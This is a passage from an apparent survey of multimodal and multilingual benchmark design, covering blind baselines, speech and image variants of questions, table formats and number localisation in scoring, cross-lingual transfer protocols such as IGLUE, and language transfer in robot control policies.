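The last row is the sum of the other two, so each model has only two independent disparities. The human column helps check whether the forms carry the same content, which they sometimes don't. For music genres, the visual form is an album cover, which reveals less about the music than a clip does. For emotions, it is a silent video with a transcript, which includes the words. People's scores drop about a third as much as Gemini's when pictures replace text, so part of that disparity probably comes from the test items. Their scores drop far less than Gemini's when sound replaces text, so that disparity comes mostly from the model's weakness in hearing.

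Directional imbalance is the difference in score when a task's two modalities are swapped. Gemini did 8.8 points better choosing a text for a picture than choosing a picture for a text. Wang and colleagues report the drop in the opposite direction, which contradicts their own scores. The people they tested also did better choosing a text for a picture, by 3.8 points. Some of the imbalance may arise because a model choosing among four pictures has to process four instead of one. With sound and vision, the two directions differed by only 1.9 points, though both scores were low.

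Presenting the same content in two forms at once sometimes lowers a model's score. When the context was visual and the answer options were text, adding sound to the context reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 85.2% to 79.8%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% with both sound and vision, slightly above its score with vision alone.

### Blind baselines

An image question tests vision only if a model needs the image to answer it. A blind baseline runs the model again without the image to show how many questions it can answer from the words alone. Comparing results on two forms of the same question would miss this problem, because wording that reveals the answer does so in both forms.

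Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of the scores they got with images. This ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, and was highest on medical ones. The models usually described an image anyway and reasoned from that description, without mentioning that none had been provided.

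ReXVQA is a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, which cannot process images, on the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test answers. It had evidently learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, much as earlier models learned to spot a negation in the sentence-pair test.

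Researchers have to run and read a blind baseline with some care:

- **The prompt changes the result.** GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when the prompt admitted that there was no image and asked for a guess. A baseline that asks openly for guesses therefore understates how much a model can get from the words.
- **Guessing counts towards the score.** Asadi and colleagues divide the blind score by the normal score. On a yes/no test, a model with 50% blind and 70% normally would keep 71% of its score, although the blind half is pure luck.
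- **More models and more attempts mean more lucky hits.** *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 image questions (46%) correctly without the image. But if five models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. Discarding all 2,190 questions would throw away many good ones.

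Repeating the test helps to separate lucky guesses from questions whose text gives away the answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the images solved 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four in all three. One of the tasks it solved asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, where a flood or mudslide is the obvious guess.

The best score without images can be higher than the worst score with them. On the 960 items of *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, adds a control that removes the question but keeps the image and the options. This catches items in which one option stands out as the right answer whatever the question is.

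### Varying speech, image and language together

Few benchmarks vary text, image and speech at once. *EverydayMMQA* (Alam, Shahroor and colleagues, 2025) presents OASIS, a benchmark built for 18 Arab countries. It has about 920,000 photographs and 14.8 million question-answer pairs in English, Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic and Levantine Arabic. A model can get each question as text or speech, with or without the photograph.

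Language models wrote search queries for each country, and a web search set to that country returned openly licensed images. The team removed duplicates, advertisements, charts and screenshots, then had a language model write one open-ended, one multiple-choice and two true/false questions about each photograph. The Arabic versions are translations, so the same questions about local pictures appear in each language. The spoken versions exist only in English and Modern Standard Arabic because the team found no reliable speech generator for the dialects. Most of the speech is synthetic, but people recorded 141 hours.

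The runs with text alone double as blind baselines. These are GPT-4.1's 2025 scores on the multiple-choice questions:

| Language | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.61 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 thus answered most questions without the photographs. Alam and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on part of OASIS, which raised its English score without the photographs from 0.67 to 0.92. As with the chest X-rays, the questions contain patterns that a model can learn.

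The photograph reduced English's lead over Modern Standard Arabic from 7 points to 2 and its lead over Egyptian from 21 to 17. Alam and colleagues take this as a sign that pictures reduce differences between languages. That may be right, but a score of 0.98 leaves English almost no room for improvement, so its lead would shrink even if the photograph helped every language equally. The open-ended answers, whose scores have more room to rise, are a better basis for this comparison.

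Models consistently scored higher on typed questions than on spoken ones, and the photograph recovered most of the loss. It is hard to tell how much of that loss comes from the models, because the synthetic Arabic speech was of only moderate quality and recognition software made far more errors on it than on the synthetic English. *Transcribe, Then Reason* warns that garbled synthetic speech can create a modality gap where none exists, and reports no gap once the speech was intelligible. As a useful safeguard, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) supplements the typed and spoken versions with a speech recogniser's transcript of the recording, which the same language model answers. OASIS also includes transcripts, and models scored lower on them than on the original text.

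*MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 27,000 questions in ten languages about eight Asian countries. Local experts wrote questions about pictures, then rephrased each one so that it made sense without the picture, and software read the rephrased version aloud. Each question exists in English and in the local language. Averaged over models, answers agreed across languages 48% of the time and rarely agreed across text, image and speech more than 67% of the time.

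In the reported results, models did best on text, then images, then speech. Part of this ordering may reflect differences in the questions, because the benchmark also has a separate set of text-only questions that didn't suit a picture. The fair comparison uses the rephrased questions. On spoken English questions, Qwen did better with a local accent than with a neutral one for six of the national sets, and Gemini did for five. A local accent hints at the country in question, so the recordings also contained information that the written questions did not.

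Other spoken benchmarks cover more languages. *Towards Multilingual spoken Visual Question Answering system using Cross-Attention* introduces 658,111 pairs of spoken questions and answers about images, in English, German, Spanish and French. *Afri-MCQA* has about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 African languages, all created by native speakers and available as parallel text and speech. Models scored almost zero on open-ended questions about images when the question was in an African language or spoken. These scores are too low to measure the interaction between speech and language.

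## Adding tables, charts and other structured data

The meaning of a table entry depends on its position. A paragraph might contain the sentence "Alba handled 1,234.5 tonnes of freight in 2024". The matching table cell would contain only "1,234.5", and the reader would have to find the port from the row and the year from the column. A chart shows the same kind of data with bars or lines.

### Reading by row and column

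Three invented ports are enough to show what this involves:

| Port | Freight 2024 (tonnes) | Freight 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alba | 1,234.5 | 1,310 |
| Brava | 980 | 1,402.5 |
| Cala | 1,105.5 | 1,050 |

Finding how much freight Alba handled in 2024 requires looking up one cell. Finding which port handled the most in 2025 requires comparing the cells in a column. Finding the total for 2024 (3,320 tonnes) requires aggregation, which means combining several cells, and misreading one makes the answer wrong. If the table also had columns for passenger numbers in 2024 and 2025, the label "2024" would appear twice, and the reader would need the heading above it to know which column is which. Tables in real reports often have several levels of headings, and some contain smaller tables.

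*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models locate rows, columns and cells in images of tables. GPT-5.2 returned the right column for a given column number 93% to 96% of the time, but the right row no more than 5.1% of the time. Some of the errors came from the counting rule in the usual prompt, which starts at zero and leaves out the header row. Stating this rule raised GPT-5.2's score for finding the first cell by 83.8 points compared with a prompt that omitted it, but lowered its score on one lookup task by 52.7 points. Scores on such tasks therefore partly measure whether a model follows an unfamiliar way of counting.

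### Writing the table out or drawing it

To give a model a table as text, a designer has to serialise it, or write it out as one string of characters. Markdown separates cells with vertical bars and CSV usually with commas. HTML and LaTeX need more markup but can record that a heading spans two columns. *RealHiTBench* (2025), a benchmark of complex tables, uses LaTeX for this reason. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, Markdown took 42% fewer tokens (the units in which models process text) than HTML.

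The choice of format matters most for questions about a table's layout. *TableEval* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same tables in three formats. When asked about merged cells, GPT-4o scored 74.8 with HTML, 59.9 with LaTeX and 34.1 with Markdown. When asked to retrieve information, it scored 90.0, 88.0 and 88.2. TableEval's main results use Markdown, so the low scores on table structure partly reflect the format. Markdown must preserve some trace of merged cells, though, because OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70.0 on the same questions.

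To compare text with images, Ahsan and colleagues presented the tables for 700 English questions as HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, and as an image made from each. GPT-5.2 scored 57.4 with HTML text and 54.6 with the image made from it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.7 and 65.4, and Gemma 3 27B scored 53.4 and 46.1. The small model SmolVLM2 did better with images (29.7, against 21.6 with text).

GPT-5.2's small advantage with text may be partly an artefact of how Ahsan and colleagues chose the questions. They counted a question as hard if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash got it right in at most three of six combined attempts with images, and they made half of the test set hard questions. The test set therefore favours questions on which the two models did badly with images in particular.

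The gap was wider in *TeleTables*, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with HTML and 77.2% with images. *RealHiTBench* reports that images of very large tables are either cut off or too blurred to read. In its tests, models did worse with images alone than with text, but adding the image to the text helped with complex tables.

### Languages, number formats and matching

In a German version of the port table, the designer can translate the headings to "Hafen" and "Fracht" or leave them in English, and can ask the question in the table's language or another one. The answer "Brava" stays the same. But if the rows were months, the answer might be "March" or "März", and the scoring rule would need to specify which language to expect.

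Numbers are harder to score, because 1,234.5 is written as 1.234,5 in German. A scorer that requires an exact match would reject one form if the reference answer used the other, even though the value is the same. Misreading the value is a worse mistake, and an English reader who takes the German "1.234" for a decimal gets a number a thousand times too small. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, separated these errors by giving one point for the right value and another for the right format.

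Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave models the same 336 sums in six number formats. When models could answer in any format, most of the larger ones did fairly well, except Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they had to answer in the format of the question, they did worst with the German format. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised performance by 20% to 60%. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic, so exact-match scoring would have counted formatting errors as calculation errors.

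Converting each number to a value according to the conventions of its language is safer than removing all punctuation before matching. Removing punctuation turns both 1,234.5 and 1.234,5 into 12345, but it does the same to 123.45.

Zhu and colleagues developed a method called SEAT to score written answers. A language model splits the response into answers to each part of the question and compares each with the reference, and SEAT then computes an F1 score from the matches. With GPT-4o as the judge, SEAT's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of 5% of the responses, compared with 0.61 for ROUGE-L (a measure of overlapping word sequences) and 0.18 for the ordinary F1 score.

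How answers are matched to references can also greatly affect the scores of current models. Jiang and colleagues counted 81.9% of GPT-6 Astra's 8,960 answers in MInfoVisQA as correct, but only 3,925 matched the reference directly. GPT-6 Astra itself judged the other correct answers equivalent to the reference, so direct matching would have rejected nearly half of the correct answers. With two other judges, the scores of four tested models changed by between −2.4 and +1.5 points, and their ranking stayed the same.

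### M3TQA: 50 tables in 97 languages

Shu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *M3TQA* in 97 languages from 50 tables, 41 in Chinese and nine in English. The tables came from company reports and public statistics and averaged about 16 rows and eight columns. GPT-4o and DeepSeek translated each table as a grid, corrected faulty cells, and refined first the whole table and then each cell. A model then translated the result back, and the team compared it with the original using BLEU. For very short cells they compared only single words, because a two-word heading has no four-word sequence to match. They discarded about 10% of the tables, and people checked the remaining 4,349. These annotators were fluent in Chinese and English, so the back-translation is the main evidence of quality for most of the 97 languages.

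Language models wrote questions for each table in each language, and annotators selected and refined 2,916 of them, about 30 per language. Another 4,294 questions are translations of ones that people wrote in English. For these, the team linked each name in a question to its cell in the table, so that the name of a port, for example, would be spelled the same way in both.

| Task | Newly written questions | Translated questions | Rule for the answer | Score |
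|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2,258 | 1,669 | Arabic numerals | Overlap of answer sets |
| Finding cells | 337 | 1,254 | Content and coordinates of the cell | Overlap of answer sets |
| Checking a statement | 48 | 289 | "T" or "F" | F1 |
| Open question | 273 | 1,082 | Free text | ROUGE-L |

The overlap score is the number of values that appear in both the model's answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. The answer rules avoid some problems with matching across languages. For example, a model doesn't need to know the Maori word for "true". But the rule to use Arabic numerals doesn't specify whether to write 1,234.5 or 1.234,5.

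The 2,916 new questions are a weak basis for comparing tasks within a language. More than three-quarters are calculations, and only 48 are statements to check, across 97 languages. Even with the translated questions, each language has three or four statements on average.

Shu and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 did best overall, and Qwen3-32B was among the strongest open models. Scores were highest for Indo-European languages and lowest for the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba.

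The team also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 39,077 generated questions left over from building the test. This raised scores by about 10 points on average, and by more than 20 in some low-resource languages such as Maori. However, the team had put one question per table and language in the test and left the rest for training, so the models trained on the same tables that appeared in the test. Part of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with those tables.

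### MirageTVQA: tables that look scanned

M3TQA gives every table as text. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Translation and Noise*, describe MirageTVQA, which presents tables as images. They selected about 250 English tables from Wikipedia, financial documents, scientific papers and GitHub. Qwen3-32B translated the tables into 30 languages and Gemini 2.5 Pro refined the translations. The team dropped six languages because of poor back-translations, leaving 24. People wrote one question per table and Gemini wrote ten more, giving nearly 60,000 questions after translation. Language models then flagged doubtful questions for three annotators to correct.

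The team rendered each table in one of more than 40 visual styles, then made damaged copies with slight rotation, blur, compression, specks and shadows, like those in a poor scan or a phone photograph. They tested only open models. On clean images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest average exact-match score across languages, 13.6%, and scored 25.5% in English. Every model did best in English, and scores in many low-resource languages were close to zero.

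Singh and colleagues measured the effect of damage on the English images:

| Model (2025) | Clean images | Damaged images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8 | 12.9 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 8B | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 23.2 | 20.4 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 25.5 | 16.5 | 35% |

The paper reports a drop of more than 35% for the best models, but only the largest model lost that much. It fell behind the 32-billion-parameter version, which suggests a weakness specific to the larger model more than a general effect of damaged tables. Because the comparison covers only English, it can't show whether damage lowers scores more in Thai or Arabic. The benchmark has the images needed to test this, but many of its scores are too low to measure the difference.

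### MInfoVisQA: changing only the language of the visual

Jiang and colleagues separated the language of a chart or table from the language of the question. They took 87 charts and 41 tables from existing English benchmarks, each with one question. For each chart, a model wrote Python code that redraws it and stores the labels separately. The team then translated the labels into 23 languages and reran the code, so the plotted values stayed the same. They translated the text in tables cell by cell. They left numbers unchanged, so the benchmark does not test local number formats.

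Each of the 128 questions has 70 versions. In 24 versions, the visual, question and answer share a language. In the other 46, the question and answer are in English or Chinese and the visual is in another language. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered "Winter" for an English chart but answered "Autumn" for the Japanese version, which had the same data and English question.

The table compares the two changes. The last column is the average of the published scores for the 23 languages other than English.

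| Model | Everything in English | Visual in another language, question in English | Same visuals, question in the visual's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.3 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2 | 54.2 | 64.0 |
| Chart-R1 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 48.9 |

For Qwen3.5 and Chart-R1, much of the loss comes from the mismatch between the question's language and the visual's. Both scored eight to ten points higher on the same foreign visuals when the question was in the visual's language. With an English question, the model has to work out, for example, which Japanese label matches the English word, and it may have to translate the answer back. The mismatch made almost no difference for GPT-6 Astra. Translating answers can't explain the whole loss, however. On questions whose answer is the same in every language,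 such as a number, GPT-6 Astra still scored 3 points lower on foreign visuals, and MiniMax-M3 scored 11 points lower.

Averages also hide weak languages. With everything in the same language, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3 both averaged 80.4. The gap between best and worst languages was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi, which scored only 64.1 in Telugu. One question is worth 0.8 points, so these gaps equal 10 and 26 questions.

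Translation may explain some of the differences. Automatic checks flagged 7,329 of the 8,960 versions for review. Two reviewers inspected every version, had faulty ones regenerated and eventually accepted them all, but did not count the corrections. Both were native Chinese speakers who knew English and relied on translation tools for the other 22 languages.

### What real documents add

Redrawn tables have a uniform layout and fill the image. To test models on real pages, *INDOTABVQA* (Gautam, Dravichi and Harit, 2026) uses 1,593 images of Indonesian government, school, business and health documents. Each image has one question, written in Indonesian and translated into English, Hindi and Arabic. Native speakers checked the translations. Only the language of the question changes, while MInfoVisQA does the reverse, keeping the questions in English and varying the language of the image.

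GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 72.2% when the questions were in Indonesian, 44.6% in English, 26.0% in Hindi and 21.4% in Arabic. Part of this drop is probably due to scoring. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is in the language of the question, so a model that copies the right Indonesian label in reply to a Hindi question gets no credit. On a second measure, which compares meaning, the drop from Indonesian to Arabic was 33 points instead of 51. The containment rule can also accept wrong answers, such as "15" when the reference answer is "5".

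A page may contain several tables, and the model has to find the right one. When Gautam and colleagues added the coordinates of each table to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 44.6% to 52.7% with English questions but only from 72.2% to 72.6% with Indonesian ones. With Indonesian questions, GPT-4o scored 65.9% on tables without cell borders and 74.0% on those with them, though some smaller models did better without borders.

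The results by question type are less informative. Comparison questions make up only 1.6% of the dataset, or about 17 in the test set, and Llama 3.2 got all of them right in Indonesian. GPT-4o scored higher on aggregation (74.4%) than on lookup (64.6%), even though adding up cells requires finding them first, so the aggregation questions were probably easier in other respects.

Zhu and colleagues took the 617 tables in TableEval from financial, industry, academic and government documents published in 2024, partly to reduce contamination. The tables are in Simplified Chinese (364), Traditional Chinese (114) and English (139), but all 2,325 questions are in Simplified Chinese. Of the 19 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, o1-preview scored highest at 83.4, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 83.3. Most models did slightly better on the English tables than on the Simplified Chinese ones, but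 the two sets contain different tables, so the gap may not be due to the language.

The effect of structure is clearer, though smaller than the drops of 10% to 15% that Zhu and colleagues report in their summary for nested and hierarchical tables compared with flat ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored 2 to 7 points lower on the 243 hierarchical tables than on ordinary tables with headings at the top. They scored 10 to 16 points lower on nested tables, but there are only 13 of those.

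### Tables alongside photographs and speech

Few benchmarks combine tables with several languages, and fewer add anything else. Zhu and colleagues list ten earlier table benchmarks, nine in English and one in Chinese. Singh and colleagues describe separate work on English tables as text, English tables as images and multilingual tables as text. Jiang and colleagues compare their benchmark with nine others, six of which are only in English. Of the eight for which they count questions, none has both charts and tables. The largest multilingual one, *POLYCHARTQA* (2025), has 26,151 questions in ten languages, all about charts.

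The broader suites each lack one of the parts: General-Bench is only in English, MLM has no speech and OASIS has no charts.

Testing tables separately from text also changes which questions a benchmark can include. Two of the sources for TABVERSE, HybridQA and FEVEROUS, have questions that need both a table and a passage of text. Ahsan and colleagues kept only questions that a model can answer from a single table, which made the comparison of formats fair but removed those that require combining tables and text.

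The same loss occurred by accident in MInfoVisQA. One source image had a table about tying knots next to a circular diagram, and the question asked what an orange circle in the diagram stood for. The first reconstruction kept the table but dropped the diagram, so the image no longer contained the answer. A reviewer noticed, and the team changed the instructions to require reconstructing the whole image.

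## Testing whether a skill transfers to a new language or task

Most of the tests described so far compare a finished model's scores under different conditions. A transfer test also controls what the model learns before it is tested, so that a good score in a new language has to come from something it learned elsewhere. Researchers use five main designs. In this table, the skill is answering questions about photographs and the new language is Swahili.

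| Design | What the model learns from | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | English questions | Swahili questions |
| Few-shot transfer | English questions, then a few in Swahili | Swahili questions |
| Translate-test | English questions | Swahili questions after machine translation into English |
| Multitask comparison | Several tasks for one model, one task each for the others | Every task |
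| Held-out combination | English questions about photographs and Swahili questions about written text | Swahili questions about photographs |

Manea and Libovický describe zero-shot transfer as one of the most common ways to test multilingual models. In these tests, the model has normally already been trained on plain text in the target language.

In a translate-test, a program translates the test examples from a language such as Swahili into English, so the model needs no Swahili. The score measures how well a developer could do with an English model and a translation program. A multilingual model that scores lower is hard to justify for that task.

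A multitask comparison is fair only if the single-task models have the same design and get as much training. It also needs a separate score for each task, since joint training can help one task and not another, as it did on MLM.

Holding a combination of two skills out of the training data is the most direct way to measure whether a model can combine them. This requires control over both the languages and the input forms in that data, which few studies have. Some recent robotics work comes close to that level of control.

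### IGLUE: English training, 19 other languages

Bugliarello and colleagues built IGLUE in 2022 as the first suite to test models of images and text on several tasks in many languages. The models they tested had 185 to 377 million parameters, very small by current standards, so the scores are now of historical interest. The design is still a useful reference because it applies three of the five protocols to the same data.

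| Dataset | Task | English training items | Other languages | Most few-shot items per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVNLI | Decide whether a sentence follows from a photograph, contradicts it or neither | 541,000 | 4 | 168 |
| xGQA | Answer a question about a photograph | 943,000 | 7 | 1,490 |
| MaRVL | Decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 86,000 | 5 | 80 |
| xFlickrCo | Match photographs and captions | 145,000 | 7 | 100 |
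| WIT | Match Wikipedia images and captions | 500,000 | 10 | None |

The last two datasets both test retrieval, so there are four tasks. The 20 languages, including English, come from 11 families and use nine scripts, but half of them appear in only one dataset. Swahili and Tamil, for instance, appear only in MaRVL, and they have no few-shot items because the team found such items too difficult to collect.

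An example, or "shot", in IGLUE is an image with all the text written about it. In xGQA, for example, the first image comes with 27 questions. IGLUE provides a fixed set of examples for each language because few-shot results depend heavily on which examples a researcher picks.

Bugliarello and colleagues tested four multilingual models and five English ones. The multilingual models mUNITER and xUNITER were trained on English image captions and on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. M3P was also trained on English captions in which some words were replaced by dictionary translations. UC2 was trained on captions machine-translated into Czech, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The team then fine-tuned every model on the English training items.

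The table gives the results for UC2, which had the best zero-shot scores on every dataset except WIT. The last two columns average over the languages other than English and differ only in the language of the test text. For the two retrieval datasets, the score is the share of captions for which the right image ranked first.

| Dataset | English test | Zero-shot | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
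| XVNLI | 76.4 | 62.1 | 73.7 |
| xGQA | 55.2 | 29.4 | 50.2 |
| MaRVL | 70.6 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| xFlickrCo, finding the image | 37.4 | 20.3 | 36.0 |
| WIT, finding the image | 17.9 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

Translating the test gave the best results on every dataset, with an advantage of 6.5 to 21.6 points when comparing the best model under each method. The English models did about as well on the translated questions as the multilingual models, so multilingual training gave no clear benefit there.

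The design favours translation on xGQA and XVNLI, whose test items were translated from English. Translating them back largely restores the original wording. UC2 gained only 5.8 points from translation on MaRVL and 4.9 on WIT, where the text was new in each language. But it gained 15.7 on xFlickrCo, where native speakers wrote most of the captions without seeing the English, so this bias can't fully explain the gains from translation.

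A few examples in the target language helped on only one dataset. With the most examples available, the four models gained between 0.3 and 2.1 points on XVNLI and changed by about half a point or less on xFlickrCo. On MaRVL, M3P lost 6.2 points and fell to chance level.

On xGQA, by contrast, the gains were 13 to 27 points. Training on one image and its 27 questions raised mUNITER's score in Korean from 4.2 to 19.4. A model answers xGQA by choosing among 1,842 English answers, and Bugliarello and colleagues think the examples mainly taught it to connect questions in the new language to those answers. They found that yes/no questions improved least, which fits this explanation.

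To find out how many examples the other tasks need, they gave the models up to 1,500 captioned photographs in German and Japanese. With 1,000 photographs, UC2's score for finding the image that matches a caption rose from 28.6 to 30.6 in German and from 24.3 to 28.9 in Japanese. They concluded, partly by extrapolating from these runs, that a significant gain may take thousands of examples.

They also looked for what makes a language hard. Zero-shot scores generally rose with the number of Wikipedia articles in a language, a rough measure of the text available for training, though not clearly on WIT. Scores were less closely related to grammatical similarity to English, and on MaRVL models scored slightly worse on the more similar languages. But each dataset has only four to ten target languages, so one or two unusual ones could change either pattern.

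Whether a model had trained on images paired with text in the language probably mattered too. On xFlickrCo, UC2 found the right image for 31.6% of captions in Mandarin, 28.6% in German and 24.3% in Japanese, the three target languages in which it had trained on translated captions. In the other four, it scored between 7.2% (Turkish) and 20.0% (Russian). All of these count as zero-shot scores, even those for the three languages with translated captions.

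### The same image in training and test

Bugliarello and colleagues found that some earlier tests of transfer were seriously flawed because many of the test photographs were also in the training data. Developers had trained and tested M3P and UC2 on captions of COCO photographs in several languages, including Mandarin. Of the 1,000 photographs in the Mandarin test set, 882 were also training examples in other languages. In XTD, which has COCO captions in seven languages besides English, 946 of the 1,000 test items came from COCO's training data.

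Suppose a model trains on a photograph captioned in English, "a man repairing a red bicycle", and the test asks it to find the photograph that matches a Mandarin caption with the same meaning. The model has already learned to associate this photograph with the English sentence, so it only needs to recognise that the two sentences mean the same thing. Because the test captions are new, a check for repeated text would not detect the reused photograph.

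To avoid this, a designer has to split the data by image first and then apply the same split to every language. Bugliarello and colleagues did so for XVNLI, keeping all the sentences about a photograph in the same part. For MaRVL, they showed the test images to the people collecting few-shot photographs and asked them to choose different ones. Comparing web addresses can miss duplicates. In WIT, no image address appeared in both the training and test data, but comparing the image files still turned up up to three duplicates per language.

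### Why prompted models need different tests

IGLUE's protocols assume that the researcher trains the model on the task. Most people who evaluate a large model now just write a prompt, and the model may already have been trained on the task in dozens of languages. A good score in Swahili could therefore come from transfer, from Swahili training examples or from memorised test items. Contamination experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Abbas and colleagues showed that translated copies of test items make memorisation hard to rule out. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that contamination does the most damage when a language has only one dataset, because it then destroys the only evidence of what a model can do in that language.

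With a prompted model, "few-shot" now usually means putting a few solved examples in the prompt, without any training. "Zero-shot" means leaving them out, and it no longer implies anything about what the model was trained on. It is usually impossible to compare a commercial multitask model with a single-task version, because no such version exists.

Designers therefore tend to measure the language gap on parallel items and make no claim about where a skill came from. They also still use translate-test as a prompting method. *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (2025) distinguishes two versions for vision-language models. In one, the prompt tells the model to think in English. In the other, the model first writes an English translation of the question and then answers it.

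The second version works only as well as the model translates. *TAPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on non-English mathematics problems whose English versions it solved more than 90% of the time. The better the model's own translation of a problem, the more often it got the answer right. Translating first helped only marginally compared with reasoning directly in English, but the model did far better with translations from a stronger model. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) treats translation as a choice for each question. One of its baselines gives the model a translation tool to use when it is unsure what a question means.

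Translation can also lower scores. In *VMMU* (2025), which presents a Vietnamese test with images, translating 210 questions into English reduced accuracy by 2.47 points on average, or about five questions. The study attributes the loss partly to terms from traffic rules, geography and chemistry that have no exact English equivalent. Questions first written in another language, like these, probably give a fairer picture of translate-test than questions first written in English.

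Researchers can measure transfer directly by training an open model under controlled conditions. Baiamonte and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision-language models on English data alone and on data in five languages. The multilingual training raised scores in German, French, Italian and Spanish without lowering them in English. Adding synthetic charts lowered one small model's score on science questions by 2.1 points, so extra training on one kind of material can hurt performance on another. Gheorghe and colleagues used the same approach with PaMuk-Bench, where fine-tuning closed most of the language gap.

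These experiments measure only the effect of the added data, since a model may already have practised the task in the target language.

### Robots that lose their languages

Robot control is one area where the older protocols still fit, because researchers know which language a model learned the skill in. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually build one by training a vision-language model further on recorded demonstrations, nearly all with English instructions, though the base model may handle many languages.

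In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can follow instructions in Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. They machine-translated the instructions of two simulated benchmarks, one of which, LIBERO, has four groups of tasks. In its Goal group, the scene is almost the same in every task, so the robot has to rely on the instruction to know what to do. Chen and colleagues also ran every task with no instruction. The table gives the share of Goal tasks that each model completed.

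| Model | Base model's training | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Mostly English | 94.0 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | Mostly English | 96.5 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ABot-M0 | Multilingual | 97.5 | 64.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with GR00T | Multilingual | 97.5 | 95.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
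| Qwen3-VL with FAST | Multilingual | 87.5 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 |

ABot-M0 and the two Qwen3-VL models are built on versions of Qwen-VL, a multilingual vision-language model. After robot training, they kept most of their ability to follow Chinese instructions, but did little better with French instructions than with none. Chen and colleagues conclude that the languages in the base model's training cause the gap. This explains the Chinese scores better than the failure in French, or the 50.0 that Cosmos Policy scored in French with a base model trained mostly on English. The component that turns the model's output into movements also matters. The two Qwen3-VL models share a base, but the one with GR00T scored 95.5 in Chinese and the one with FAST scored 55.5.

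The models seem to have trouble mostly with the words for objects and actions. When Chen and colleagues replaced one to three nouns or verbs in each French instruction with English ones, π0.5's score on the Goal tasks rose from 9.5 to 66.0.

Running the tasks without instructions shows which ones test language. In LIBERO's Object group, ABot-M0 completed 91.5% of the tasks with no instruction and 100% with an English one. An average over all four groups therefore hides much of the failure.

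In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark in English and nine other languages. The model OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1% in English and between 50.8% (Arabic) and 65.3% (French) in the others. On the Object tasks, it scored 97.6% in French, but this is weak evidence that it understood the French instructions, because in tests by Chen and colleagues the same model lost only one point on those tasks when it had no instruction.

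The two studies also disagree about OpenVLA-OFT in Chinese. Chen and colleagues found an average loss of 28.6 points, while Dong and colleagues found 45.4. Their results for π0.5 are close (39.6 and 40.2). Different versions of OpenVLA-OFT might explain the difference.

To check their translations, Dong and colleagues translated the instructions back into English and compared the model's predictions with those for the original wording. The predictions matched 98% to 99% of the time. This is in effect a translate-test, and it suggests that a robot would lose very little accuracy if a program translated its instructions into English first. Instructions originally written in Thai or Arabic would be a harder test, since these were translated from English.

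Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, studied only Greek, with more controls. Their base model included a text component that already handled Greek. They trained the model on demonstrations with instructions in English, in machine-written Greek or in both, and repeated the training three times with different random starting points. On the Goal tasks, they also gave the robot a Greek instruction for a different task, to measure how often it succeeded by accident.

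| Language of the training instructions | English, first run | Greek, three runs | Wrong instruction, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.2 | 9.0, 9.2, 9.2 | 7.6 |
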